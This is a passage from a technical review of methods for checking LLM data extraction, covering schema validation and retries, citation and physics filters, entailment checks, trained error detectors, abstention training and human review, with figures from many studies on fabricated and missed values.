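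Nine known errors are too few to judge how well either model would do in general. But a checker can add its own misreading to another model's record. If the program had applied Qwen's correction, it would have added a false threshold to a correct record.

Running the same model again would not have helped much either. In a repeat extraction, DeepSeek returned the same value for all 76 fields on each of four inputs, so it repeated both of its errors. Qwen returned the same value for 74 or 75 fields, including the abort threshold.

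The available comparisons leave a clear gap:

| Comparison | Tested on extraction | Tested on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same context or fresh context | Gero and colleagues: separate calls did better than one prompt. Polak and Morgan: fresh chats lowered recall. | Dhuliawala and colleagues, Tsui and Song |
| Same model or different model | No direct comparison. Wu and colleagues tested only checks between different models. | Lu and colleagues and Song |
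| All three on the same errors | None found | Song, with planted errors |

The other tasks were mainly reasoning, question answering and reviews of generated work. In many of them, the checker had nothing new to consult, but an extraction checker can reread the document. Rereading should help when the extractor overlooked a sentence or filled in a missing value with a typical one, as with the 500 mg dose. It should help less when the definition is ambiguous or the sentence is easy to misread. In those cases, a better definition may help more than a second model.

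To investigate why a particular extractor misses its own errors, a developer can give the same extracted values to the same model in a fresh prompt and to a different model, and ask each to check them. The test set needs real errors from the extractor and enough correct values to measure false alarms.

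## Checks by rules, validators and separately trained models

A check from outside the extracting model is useful because its mistakes should be largely unrelated to the extractor's. For example, a program that compares a date with a required format doesn't read sentences, so it can't misread one the way the extractor can. But an outside check covers only what somebody built into it, such as a date format, a law of physics or one dataset's labelling conventions.

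### Retrying until the record is valid

The simplest outside check tests a record against the schema and, if the record fails, sends the error message back to the model. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* allows three such retries. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran a similar loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. The models did question-answering tasks in three stages, starting with entity extraction. Pydantic, a Python data-validation library, checked the output of each stage.

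The retries nearly always produced a valid record in the end. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three stages, and 24 of the 25 failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Haiku put all 475 of its first answers inside code fences, which a strict JSON parser rejects. After one error message, 240 of the second answers were valid. Many of the fenced answers also contained a text field that was too long, but the parser stopped at the fence, so the error message didn't cover the length. In all 24 failed runs, the same field was too long on every attempt, and 23 of those runs received only one message about the length before the retries ran out. Verma recommends removing the fence before validating, so that the first message is about the length, but didn't test this.

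The content of the feedback message can make a large difference. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a validator for translations of text into formal logic. Given up to three new attempts at 500 rejected translations, the model repaired 4.8% with no explanation, 22.8% with a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when shown the formulas that the validator would accept. Showing those formulas comes close to giving away the answer, though. *PARSE* (2025) reports that detailed, staged feedback cut extraction errors by 92% within the first retry, compared with simply prompting again. It also nearly tripled the response time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

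*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues for validating and retrying one field at a time, so that an early mistake can't influence later fields. If each of 20 fields has a 90% chance of being right, the whole record has only a 12% chance. One independent retry for each wrong field raises those chances to 99% and 82%.

This works only if the validator detects every wrong value and the retries are independent. A format check can't detect a dose that is plausible but wrong, so it would never trigger a retry. Retries aren't always independent either, as Haiku's overlong fields show.

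Constrained decoding prevents most format errors by blocking any token that would break the schema. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it raised the rate of valid output in five small models from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. It fixed errors such as a number written as text, but not mistakes in following the instructions.

### Valid records with false values

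This record for the invented clinical note would pass the schema check:

```
{"diagnoses": ["colon cancer"],
 "metformin_dose_mg": 500,
 "allergies": [],
 "next_visit": "2027-03-30"}
```

All four values are wrong, even the date, which now has the right format but should be 3 March.

A validator can also reject a good value. In Verma's study, one GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. This matched the name, but the schema required identifiers to start with a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly because its text ran slightly over the length limits, and all 18 length errors disappeared when Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits. The study didn't assess whether the content was correct, so its high completion rate isn't evidence of accuracy.

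Retries are riskier when a required value is missing from the source. If the schema requires a metformin dose, for instance, the model can pass validation only by making one up.

No one appears to have directly tested this kind of retry by comparing fabrication rates before and after it on fields with no answer in the source, but several experiments come close.

Usman also ran the test with the unseen replies under constrained decoding, where the model can't refuse in prose. Five open-weight models fabricated values in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema had no escape value, and in 100% when it did. Across 203 trials, they never used the escape value in the three fields where they fabricated values. They used it 12 times in a fourth field, which recorded how controversial the post was, so the option was available to them.

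In the support-ticket test, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't fill in the form honestly, so it returned JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". A validate-and-retry loop would treat this as a format error and prompt the model again. Usman's experiment ended at the first answer, so we don't know whether Opus would have filled in the form anyway after a retry.

A check for missing fields doesn't help if the model always guesses. *CASCADE* (2026), a system that predicts the effects of changes to gene networks, includes such a check for one field with a fixed list of choices. In a test of three ambiguous queries on two models, both models filled the field every time, so the check never ran.

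The closest evidence on retries comes from *Show Your Work* (2026), which tested ten small open-weight models on questions about US company filings. The models had to support their answers with evidence that a program could check. Retrying after a failed check raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 points. But it never reduced what the paper calls confident-wrong answers, and it significantly increased them for four models. For Phi-4, 16 of the 177 retried answers became confident-wrong. According to the paper, this may happen because the model keeps its wrong value on the second try and cites a different line of the filing where that value happens to appear.

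Retries can turn an error the program had caught into one it accepts. Letting the models reason before answering worked better on this measure, reducing confident-wrong answers for all five models that had a reasoning mode, but it also multiplied the number of generated tokens by 8 to 67.

### Checks that use knowledge of the subject

Validators can include some medical knowledge. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a validator that checks medical code formats, permitted ranges and safety flags, then lists the errors field by field in a repair prompt. A range check would catch a metformin dose of 50,000 mg but miss an invented dose of 500 mg, because 500 mg is within the normal range.

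#### Solar cell physics

The perovskite project runs two further checks after its format loop. One searches the paper for every extracted number and deletes any it can't find. Because authors write numbers in different ways, an efficiency of 21.3% also counts as found if the paper contains 0.213 or the rounded figure 21%. This keeps correct values from being deleted, but it would also let an invented 21.3% pass if the paper mentions 21% for some other reason.

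The other check uses the relationship between four measurements. Under standard test light:

efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) / 100

The program discards a record if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Suppose a paper describes two cells. The first has a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80, which gives an efficiency of 21.1%. If the extractor combines these with the second cell's efficiency of 22.5%, the record fails. Searching the paper for each number would miss this error, because all the numbers appear there. The formula would still miss a record that lists all four of the second cell's measurements under the first cell's materials.

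Of the 4,279 extracted records in the project's comparison, 99.6% satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 older, hand-entered records. The pipeline discards records that fail the formula, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model is more accurate than people. The project also reports precision above 90% for Claude Sonnet 4 on 101 cells from 20 papers. This was measured before filtering, so it doesn't show how many errors or correct values the two checks removed.

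#### Invented legal citations

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) evaluated their filter in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used DeepSeek V3 to extract the main legal issues from 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments, along with the laws and cases relevant to each issue. The program ran a judgment again if the output was malformed or broke the schema, but it deleted any citation that wasn't in the judgment. This division is sensible because a retry would give the model a chance to invent a citation that passes the check.

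Courts write the same citation in many ways, so a parser first converts citations to standard identifiers where it can. The filter keeps a citation if its wording or identifier matches one in the judgment, or if its number and year appear there within 100 characters of each other. Two tax-law experts checked the results for 50 judgments:

| | Before filter | After filter |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 264 | 228 |
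| Invented | 31 (11.7%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Valid | 233 | 226 |

The filter removed 29 of the 31 invented citations and only 7 valid ones. The two it missed had a number and year that matched figures in the judgment, but they named the wrong court.

Twelve of the 31 were phrases from the judgment that the model had wrongly labelled as legal principles. The other 19, or 7% of the 264 citations, had no basis in the text. For principles, the experts compiled a list of 182 accepted ones, and the filter removes any that aren't on it.

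Most of the remaining errors were citations attached to the wrong issue. After filtering, the experts considered only 73% to 74% of the citations relevant to their issue. Most of the others were genuine citations from the judgment. For instance, a taxpayer may have cited a law that the judge did not rely on. The filter can confirm that a citation exists, but deciding whether it belongs to an issue requires understanding the judge's reasoning.

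### Entailment checking

Natural language inference (NLI) models address part of this problem. Given two texts, they classify whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, use one in ProMem, a system that extracts facts about a user from long conversations so that an AI assistant can remember them. The check works as follows:

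1. The program matches each extracted entry to the most relevant turn in the conversation.
2. The NLI model tests whether that turn entails the entry. If it does, the entry stays.
3. If not, an LLM splits the entry into atomic facts (the smallest separate claims), and the NLI model tests each one against the same turn.
4. An LLM revises or discards the facts that fail, and the program puts the entry back together.

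In the clinical note, "Father died of colon cancer at 61" doesn't entail "The patient has colon cancer", so this check should catch an error that a text search would miss. Splitting also preserves correct information. If an entry says the patient takes 500 mg of metformin for type 2 diabetes, but the note doesn't support the dose, the check can remove only the dose.

Yang and colleagues tested ProMem on HaluMem, a set of conversations with labelled facts, and removed one part at a time. All figures are percentages:

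| Version | Facts recovered | Entries correct | Questions answered correctly | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4 | 94.7 | 63.4 | 17.4 |
| No entailment check | 80.8 | 93.4 | 60.4 | 21.4 |
| No search for omissions | 69.5 | 94.5 | 58.5 | 18.0 |
| Single extraction | 54.0 | 92.6 | 50.6 | 25.1 |

The entailment check removed about a fifth of the errors, raising the share of correct entries by 1.25 points. It had a larger effect when a model later answered questions from the stored facts, reducing hallucinated answers by four points. The search for omissions improved the record itself more than the entailment check did. It compares the draft with a separately extracted list of events and adds any event that has no close match in the draft. This recovered another 12% of the facts without making the entries less accurate.

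In a separate count, the entailment check flagged 108 of 1,284 items from GPT-4o-mini, or 8.4%. If most of these had been real errors that ProMem then fixed, accuracy should have risen by far more than 1.25 points, so many of the flagged items were probably already right or still wrong after revision.

One likely cause is that the check compares each entry with a single turn. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user talks about extreme sports and later calls them "these activities". The later turn alone doesn't entail anything about extreme sports, so a correct entry could fail the check.

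### Logical rules and rebuilt documents

Extracted facts can also be checked against one another. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirroring for DocRE*, did this for relations that may span a whole document. The extractor returns triplets, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A program then applies five kinds of rule:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Inference | If Pantabangan is in Nueva Ecija, and Nueva Ecija is in the Philippines, then Pantabangan is in the Philippines. |
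| One-to-one | The Beibu Gulf Economic Rim can't have both China and Vietnam as its country. |
| Mutual exclusion | Lansing can't be both the capital of Michigan and a region that contains Michigan. |
| Direction | If SpaceX developed a product, the product didn't develop SpaceX. |
| Entity type | A head of government must be a person. |

When two triplets conflict, the rules show that at most one is right, but the LLM still has to choose between them. The rules don't catch a false triplet that conflicts with nothing.

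In another step, the LLM looks for omissions by writing a paragraph using only the extracted triplets, comparing it with the original document and listing what is missing. Comparing two texts should be easier for the model than identifying what a list has left out. However, a triplet with a slightly wrong relation can produce almost the same sentence as the right one, so the comparison may miss the error.

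The F1 scores rose sharply after two rounds of both kinds of feedback:

| Model | DocRED, development set | Re-DocRED, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4 → 53.9 | 6.7 → 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 21.3 → 43.7 | 18.3 → 35.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.1 → 62.6 | 37.7 → 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4 → 69.6 | 40.6 → 63.3 |

These gains are far larger than those from asking a model to correct itself, but some of them probably come from information that the first prompt lacked. Han and colleagues say their method needs no labelled answers, but its inference rules follow an earlier method that mines rules from annotated data, so they can reflect the annotators' habits. For example, if the extractor finds that the Philippine Legislature is part of the Philippines, a rule adds that the Philippines has the Philippine Legislature as a part. This can raise recall on a dataset that counts both relations, even though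 the model has found nothing new in the document.

The comparison with repeated extraction is also unclear. An earlier method that combines five extractions had a published F1 of 67.5 with GPT-4o on DocRED, only 2.1 points behind. When Han and colleagues ran that method on the Re-DocRED test set, it scored 41.5.

Performance peaked in the second or third round and then fluctuated. Han and colleagues suggest that the rules and the rebuilt document sometimes introduce false triplets, which the model may choose over correct ones.

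### SCIR's trained detectors

Rules have to be written or mined in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCIR*, instead trained models to find the errors. Fang and colleagues published the work at AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026. Their system adds three checkers to an existing extractor, all based on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model:

- A pruning classifier accepts or rejects each extraction. Accepted ones leave the loop.
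- A redundancy detector lists items in the rejected extractions that shouldn't be there.
- An omission detector lists items that are missing.

The program adds these findings and any format errors to the prompt, and the extractor runs again. Fang and colleagues allow at most two rounds of revision.

The checkers were trained on GPT-4's answers to questions from IEPile, a large collection of extraction data. Comparing these answers with the original labels produced more than 100,000 examples of surplus items, missing items and correct answers. Because GPT-4 had actually made these errors, they should be better training material than errors planted at random.

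The table shows F1 before and after adding SCIR to Qwen3-8B, a general model, and OneKE, a model trained specifically for extraction. The column between their results shows F1 for a Llama 2 model trained on IEPile, without SCIR. None of the test sets were in the checkers' training data. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2 trained on IEPile | OneKE |
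|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF Law | events | 35.0 → 65.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 → 67.0 |
| FewFC | events | 41.3 → 77.4 | 70.1 | 80.1 → 85.1 |
| RAMS | events | 12.7 → 24.7 | 23.6 | 22.6 → 27.0 |
| WikiEvents | events | 8.3 → 15.6 | 13.9 | 12.4 → 17.0 |
| Weibo | entities | 19.0 → 34.1 | 35.0 | 35.1 → 41.4 |
| Boson | entities | 35.4 → 66.1 | 54.5 | 72.6 → 68.6 |
| CrossNER | entities | 30.9 → 61.5 | 56.5 | 60.9 → 63.7 |
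| COAE2016 | relations | 25.5 → 47.0 | 46.7 | 49.8 → 51.1 |
| SKE2020 | relations | 36.7 → 66.5 | 72.2 | 72.6 → 73.8 |
| Wiki-ZSL | relations | 16.0 → 31.6 | 36.2 | 42.2 → 43.4 |
| FewRel | relations | 17.8 → 34.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 → 45.2 |
| Average | | 25.3 → 47.7 | 46.0 | 50.0 → 53.0 |

SCIR nearly doubled Qwen3's average F1 but added only 3.0 points to OneKE's. The abstract reports an average improvement of 5.27%, which matches neither the 3.0-point gain nor the relative gain of 6.1%.

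On Boson, a set of Chinese financial texts, OneKE fell from 72.6 to 68.6, while the other extractors improved. Llama 3.1 rose from 29.7 to 58.0, Qwen3 from 35.4 to 66.1, and a DeepSeek model from 40.7 to 68.5. The scores seem to converge on a level that depends more on the checkers than on the extractor, much as repeated revision at constant rates leads to the same limit from any starting point. An extractor that starts above that level would therefore lose accuracy, as OneKE did.

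#### What the detectors learned

The gains depended on training the model that detects errors. When Fang and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-4B instead, the gains were negligible, and F1 fell on WikiEvents, Boson and SKE2020.

The detectors may have learned to recognise unsupported values, but they may also have learned how annotators label data, such as where an entity's name ends or which relations count. Llama 2 trained directly on IEPile as an extractor reached an average F1 of 46.0, and Qwen3 reached 47.7 with feedback from detectors trained on IEPile. The comparison is rough and inconclusive because the underlying models differ, but much of the gain could come from IEPile's labels, which reach Qwen3 through the feedback. That would also explain why OneKE, which had already been trained on extraction, gained so little.

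Fang and colleagues report only F1, which counts an invented name and a real name with the wrong boundaries as the same kind of error. Testing whether SCIR reduces hallucination would require counting how many of the removed items had no support in the source text.

Each detector was nearly as effective alone as with the other. With Qwen3 as the extractor, average F1 was 43.6 with only the omission detector, 44.1 with only the redundancy detector, and 47.7 with both. This is surprising because they detect opposite errors. Some of the gain may come from components both single-detector versions share, such as the trained pruning classifier. The version with neither detector scored the same as plain Qwen3 on all 11 datasets, so it seems to have left out the rest of the loop as well.

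#### Rounds and rejected results

Most of the improvement came in the first round of revision. These are average F1 scores by task:

| Revision rounds | Events | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3 | 29.8 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 40.2 | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 42.3 | 54.6 | 47.9 |
| 4 | 42.4 | 54.6 | 47.9 |

Training the loop's checkers took three hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 22 hours for a specialised extractor on the same hardware. The same checkers work with different extractors.

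SCIR's final answers include any extractions that its checkers still reject after the last round, and these aren't marked as rejected. Including them may improve F1, because a rejected extraction can contain correct items as well as wrong ones. But someone trying to keep fabricated values out of a database would want to know which records had failed.

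## Leaving a field blank or sending it to a person

A program can handle a rejected value by leaving the field blank (abstention) or sending it to a person (escalation), whereas SCIR returns the value unmarked. Both options keep the doubtful value out of the database, but a blank may omit a fact that the document states, and a review takes someone's time.

The program should also record why it left a field blank. The invented clinical note gives no metformin dose, so null is correct. But if another note gives 850 mg, the checker wrongly rejects it, and the program records null again, the clinic can't tell whether the dose was missing or rejected. Separate codes, such as "not_stated" and "needs_review", distinguish the two cases.

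A model can be wrong when it answers "not stated". In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common error was reporting a field as "not specified" when the paper contained the information. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found the opposite error too, with the model giving false information more often when a study didn't report the item.

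### Coverage and the error rate among accepted values

Two numbers describe a system that can abstain:

- coverage = accepted values / values the extractor proposed
- error rate among accepted values = wrong accepted values / accepted values

Suppose an extractor proposes 1,000 values, 100 of them wrong, and a checker scores each from 0 to 1. The program accepts values that reach a threshold and leaves the others blank.

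| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate | Correct values left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 67 | 95% | 7.1% | 17 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 37 | 85% | 4.4% | 87 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% | 312 |

Each increase in the threshold removes more right values for every wrong one. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 30 wrong values and 70 right ones. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 25 wrong values and 225 right ones, or nine right values per error. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the second increase is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong value is more than nine points.

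This works only if low-scoring values are more likely to be wrong. If the scores were random, leaving 400 values blank would remove about 40 errors and 360 correct values, and the error rate would stay at 10%. Coverage doesn't include facts the extractor never proposed, so a record with 100% coverage can still be incomplete.

### Training a model to abstain

A model can also learn to abstain during training. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, developed a method called VeriFY, which trains a model on worked examples of checking an answer. Each example, called a verification trace, has five stages:

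1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A larger model writes a second question that tests the answer, for instance by rephrasing the first question or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The first model answers this second question without seeing its original answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the second question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with an answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

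Some traces contain false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. Altinisik and colleagues therefore mask these answers, leaving them in the text the model reads but excluding them from the training objective. One version masks only the false answers, while another, span masking, masks everything up to and including the last one.

They trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions. With span masking, wrong answers fell by 34% to 76%, while correct answers fell by 1.1 to 6.0 percentage points. The table shows results for two of the models, in percent. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and declines if they disagree.

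| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 77.0 | 22.0 | 99.0 | 22.2 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 71.2 | 9.7 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 85.3 | 13.3 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 77.1 | 8.5 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 84.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 55.5 | 40.5 | 96.0 | 42.2 |
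| Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 39.2 | 14.5 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 46.6 | 11.0 | 57.6 | 19.1 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 52.2 | 19.1 | 71.3 | 26.8 |

Masking seems to have preserved correct answers more than it reduced hallucination. Span masking kept more correct answers than unmasked training for all eight models, but it also left more wrong answers for five of them.

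Altinisik and colleagues prefer the masked versions because they usually score higher on a form of F1. The ranking changes when each wrong answer loses three points. Gemma then scores 44.7 with span masking and 50.7 without masking. Qwen scores −5.1 with span masking, 13.6 without masking and 16.4 with knowledge probing.

The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the span-masked Gemma-2-9B still got 46% of its answers wrong, down from 56%. The traces also don't transfer well between models. When Gemma-2-9B trained on traces from a Qwen model, it declined only 1.5% of the trivia questions.

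Altinisik and colleagues tested VeriFY only on factual questions that models answered from memory, not on extraction. They also discarded any training trace in which the first answer was wrong and the second agreed with it. The training data therefore contained no examples of abstaining when a model repeats the same error, which often happens when it misreads an ambiguous sentence in a document.

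### Escalating claims that a loop can't settle

VERGE, the cancer symptom extractor, escalates only the claims that its loop can't settle. It escalated 61 of 4,033 claims (1.5%), of which 59 had labels that kept switching and two had technical errors.

VERGE's published precision and recall imply about 297 wrong labels in its final output, roughly 88 false positives and 209 misses. Even if all 61 escalated claims were wrong and a clinician corrected every one, about 236 errors would remain. Hooman and colleagues nonetheless present the low escalation rate as a sign that VERGE resolves most problems without help.

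The rule detects instability, which isn't the same as error. None of the 226 flagged claims that kept their original label went to a person. Including them would have raised the review load to 287 claims, or 7.1%, though the paper doesn't report how many of the 226 were wrong.

Hooman and colleagues also tried to find missed symptoms by measuring the extractor's uncertainty. From the model's relative preference for "yes" and "no", they calculated the entropy of each decision. If *p* is the probability of "yes", then:

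entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the two answers are equally likely and falls to 0 as the model becomes certain. At a 10% chance of "yes", it is 0.47.

571 "no" answers were flagged for high entropy, and 53 of them were real misses. A targeted second look recovered 5 of the 53 misses but added 35 false positives. Recall rose from 0.702 to 0.709, while precision fell from 0.849 to 0.802.

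Hooman and colleagues conclude that entropy is too imprecise for automatic correction but well suited to choosing claims for a second review. The second conclusion seems generous, because 9.3% of VERGE's flagged "no" answers were misses, compared with about 6% of all its "no" answers. A clinician would need to read about 11 flagged notes to find one miss, instead of about 17 chosen at random, and three quarters of the misses would still go unflagged.

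### Sending disagreements to reviewers

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, use disagreement between extractors to decide what a person should check. EviSearch fills a table of 133 columns from published trials of prostate cancer treatments:

1. One agent reads the whole publication, including images of its pages. Another searches the text and reads only the pages it retrieves.
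2. A third agent extracts the values itself before it sees the first two sets, then chooses a final value for each cell.
3. A verifier reads the cited page and answers the column's question for itself, then compares its answer with the proposed value.
4. The program sends a cell to a reviewer if the first two agents disagree or the verifier's answer doesn't match.

The reviewer sees the competing values beside the source page, with the relevant passage highlighted. If an agent reports that a value is missing, it has to list the pages it read and what those pages contain about that column.

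In Ahuja and colleagues' system, a verifier must read the cited page before a value enters the table. If it fails to reproduce the value, the value still goes in but is marked for the reviewer. They also tried a stricter version that kept only the values the verifier confirmed, but 53% of the values it removed were correct. The verifier had often failed to find a value that was on the page.

EviSearch scored 91.7% without human review when Claude Opus 5 compared each cell with clinicians' answers. A single pass with the same underlying model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 89.0%, and the search agent alone scored 92.3%. The full system was no more accurate than the best single agent, but the extra agents helped locate errors in the table.

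The review queue held 15.6% of cells, or about 21 per publication, and 27% of the queued cells were wrong. Correcting all the errors in the queue would raise accuracy to 95.2%, whereas reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells would raise it to 93.0%. The 95.2% figure was calculated by assuming a perfect reviewer, rather than measured with real reviewers.

When a correction reveals an unclear definition, the reviewer can also revise the schema or edit a note that the agents read in future runs. Several rounds of correction and revision raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.7%. The reviewer did not see the reference answers but was one of the researchers, so it remains unclear how much clinicians' corrections would help.

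Shared notes also carry the risk that a reviewer's mistaken rule leads every agent to the same wrong value. Because the agents would then agree, that value would not enter the review queue.

### Taking a field away from the model

Sometimes the safest choice is not to use a model for a field. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts shift-change notes for nurses at three hospitals in Taiwan. During development, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes produced an average body temperature that didn't appear in the patient's record.

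The developers told the model to use only the supplied data and add no new values, and they required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using the model to structure these readings and displayed them directly from the hospital's software. Because the software already held the readings, the model could do little more than rearrange them and might introduce errors.

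The model continued to draft other sections. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. We can't tell how many errors they caught, because Chen and colleagues didn't separate corrections from additions or changes in wording.

### Errors on which the extractor and checker agree

A system that escalates disagreements will miss an error if the extractor and checker both make it. The published accuracy figures for EviSearch give a rough idea of how much this matters:

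| Cells | Share of table | Share of lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In the review queue | 15.6% | 42% |
| Left empty by both extraction agents | 47.8% | 34% |
| All others | 36.6% | 24% |

More than half of the lost accuracy came from cells outside the review queue, much of it from cells that both agents had wrongly left empty. Both agents had also left many cells empty correctly, so a reviewer would have to check many correct blanks to find the omissions. If the queue included every cell that both agents left empty, the reviewer would have to check 63.4% of the table, or about 84 cells per publication.

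LLMs often omit information they are asked to extract. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, extracted data from 58 clinical trials with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3. Missing fields made up 87.8% of the errors. Li and colleagues suggest reviewing cases where models disagree, but this won't flag a result that all the models overlook.

A checker can also approve a wrong value and supply convincing evidence for it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped the contents of two columns and of some rows in a table of data from ten sources, which put wrong data in 40 cells. The LLM approved all 40 and cited page numbers for them. A system that sent only rejected values to a person would not have sent any of these cells.

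Comparing the outputs of different tools is more useful when they make different mistakes, as they sometimes do. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compared ChatGPT with Elicit, a research tool. At least one of them made an error at 20 data points, but they made the same error at only one. Comparing their answers would have exposed a problem at the other 19, although this is a small sample.

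Comparing two models' answers works less well when both are incomplete. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic studies. For details of the participants and operations, at least one model was correct in only about 84% of fields. Most of the problems were partial answers, such as an average without its range. If both models leave out the same range, their answers match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the omission.

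### How well people catch the errors

Sending a field to a person helps only if that person notices the error. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on extracted data. In six systematic reviews covering 9,341 data items, one team checked extractions by Claude models from 2023 and 2024, while another extracted the same data without AI.

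The AI-assisted team's data were wrong in 9.0% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the other team. It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, broke down the errors by type:

| Error | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
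| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Fabrication was the only type of error more common with AI. About 75 fabricated items (0.8%) remained after a person had checked the extractions. We don't know how many there were before the check, so we can't calculate what share the reviewers caught. The AI-assisted method still did better overall, but the remaining fabrications show that a value can pass human review without having support in the source.

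*FlowExtract* (2026) recommends that extractors favour precision over recall, citing research in which people found wrong values harder to spot than omissions. But in Gartlehner's figures, missed data were the most common error left after review, which complicates this advice. A reviewer can easily see an empty field, but has to return to the paper to find out that "not reported" is false.

Studies of AI-written medical text found more serious lapses. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 draft replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed the errors in each one. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians and found an average checking rate of 70%, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less completely. These rates may not apply directly to extraction,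 because a single field with its source beside it should be easier to check than a whole message.

In the earlier example of 1,000 values, a threshold of 0.9 would send 400 to a person, 88 of them wrong. If the reviewer caught every error, only the 12 errors among the values the system accepted would remain. If the reviewer missed 30% of the errors, about 38 would remain, and the reviewer would have approved most of them.

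Checking everything would remove much of the time saved by automating extraction. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* proposes checking a sample instead, weighted towards the steps where errors are most likely or most harmful. For extraction, the sample should also include some randomly chosen values and blanks that the system accepted, because checking only the items sent for review doesn't measure how many errors the system missed. If a reviewer checks 300 random accepted values and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted values is below 1%.

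That estimate assumes the reviewer would have noticed any errors. One precaution is to have the reviewer find the value in the document before seeing the model's answer, as EviSearch's verifier does. This takes longer than approving a displayed value, so it is more practical for a small sample than for the whole queue.
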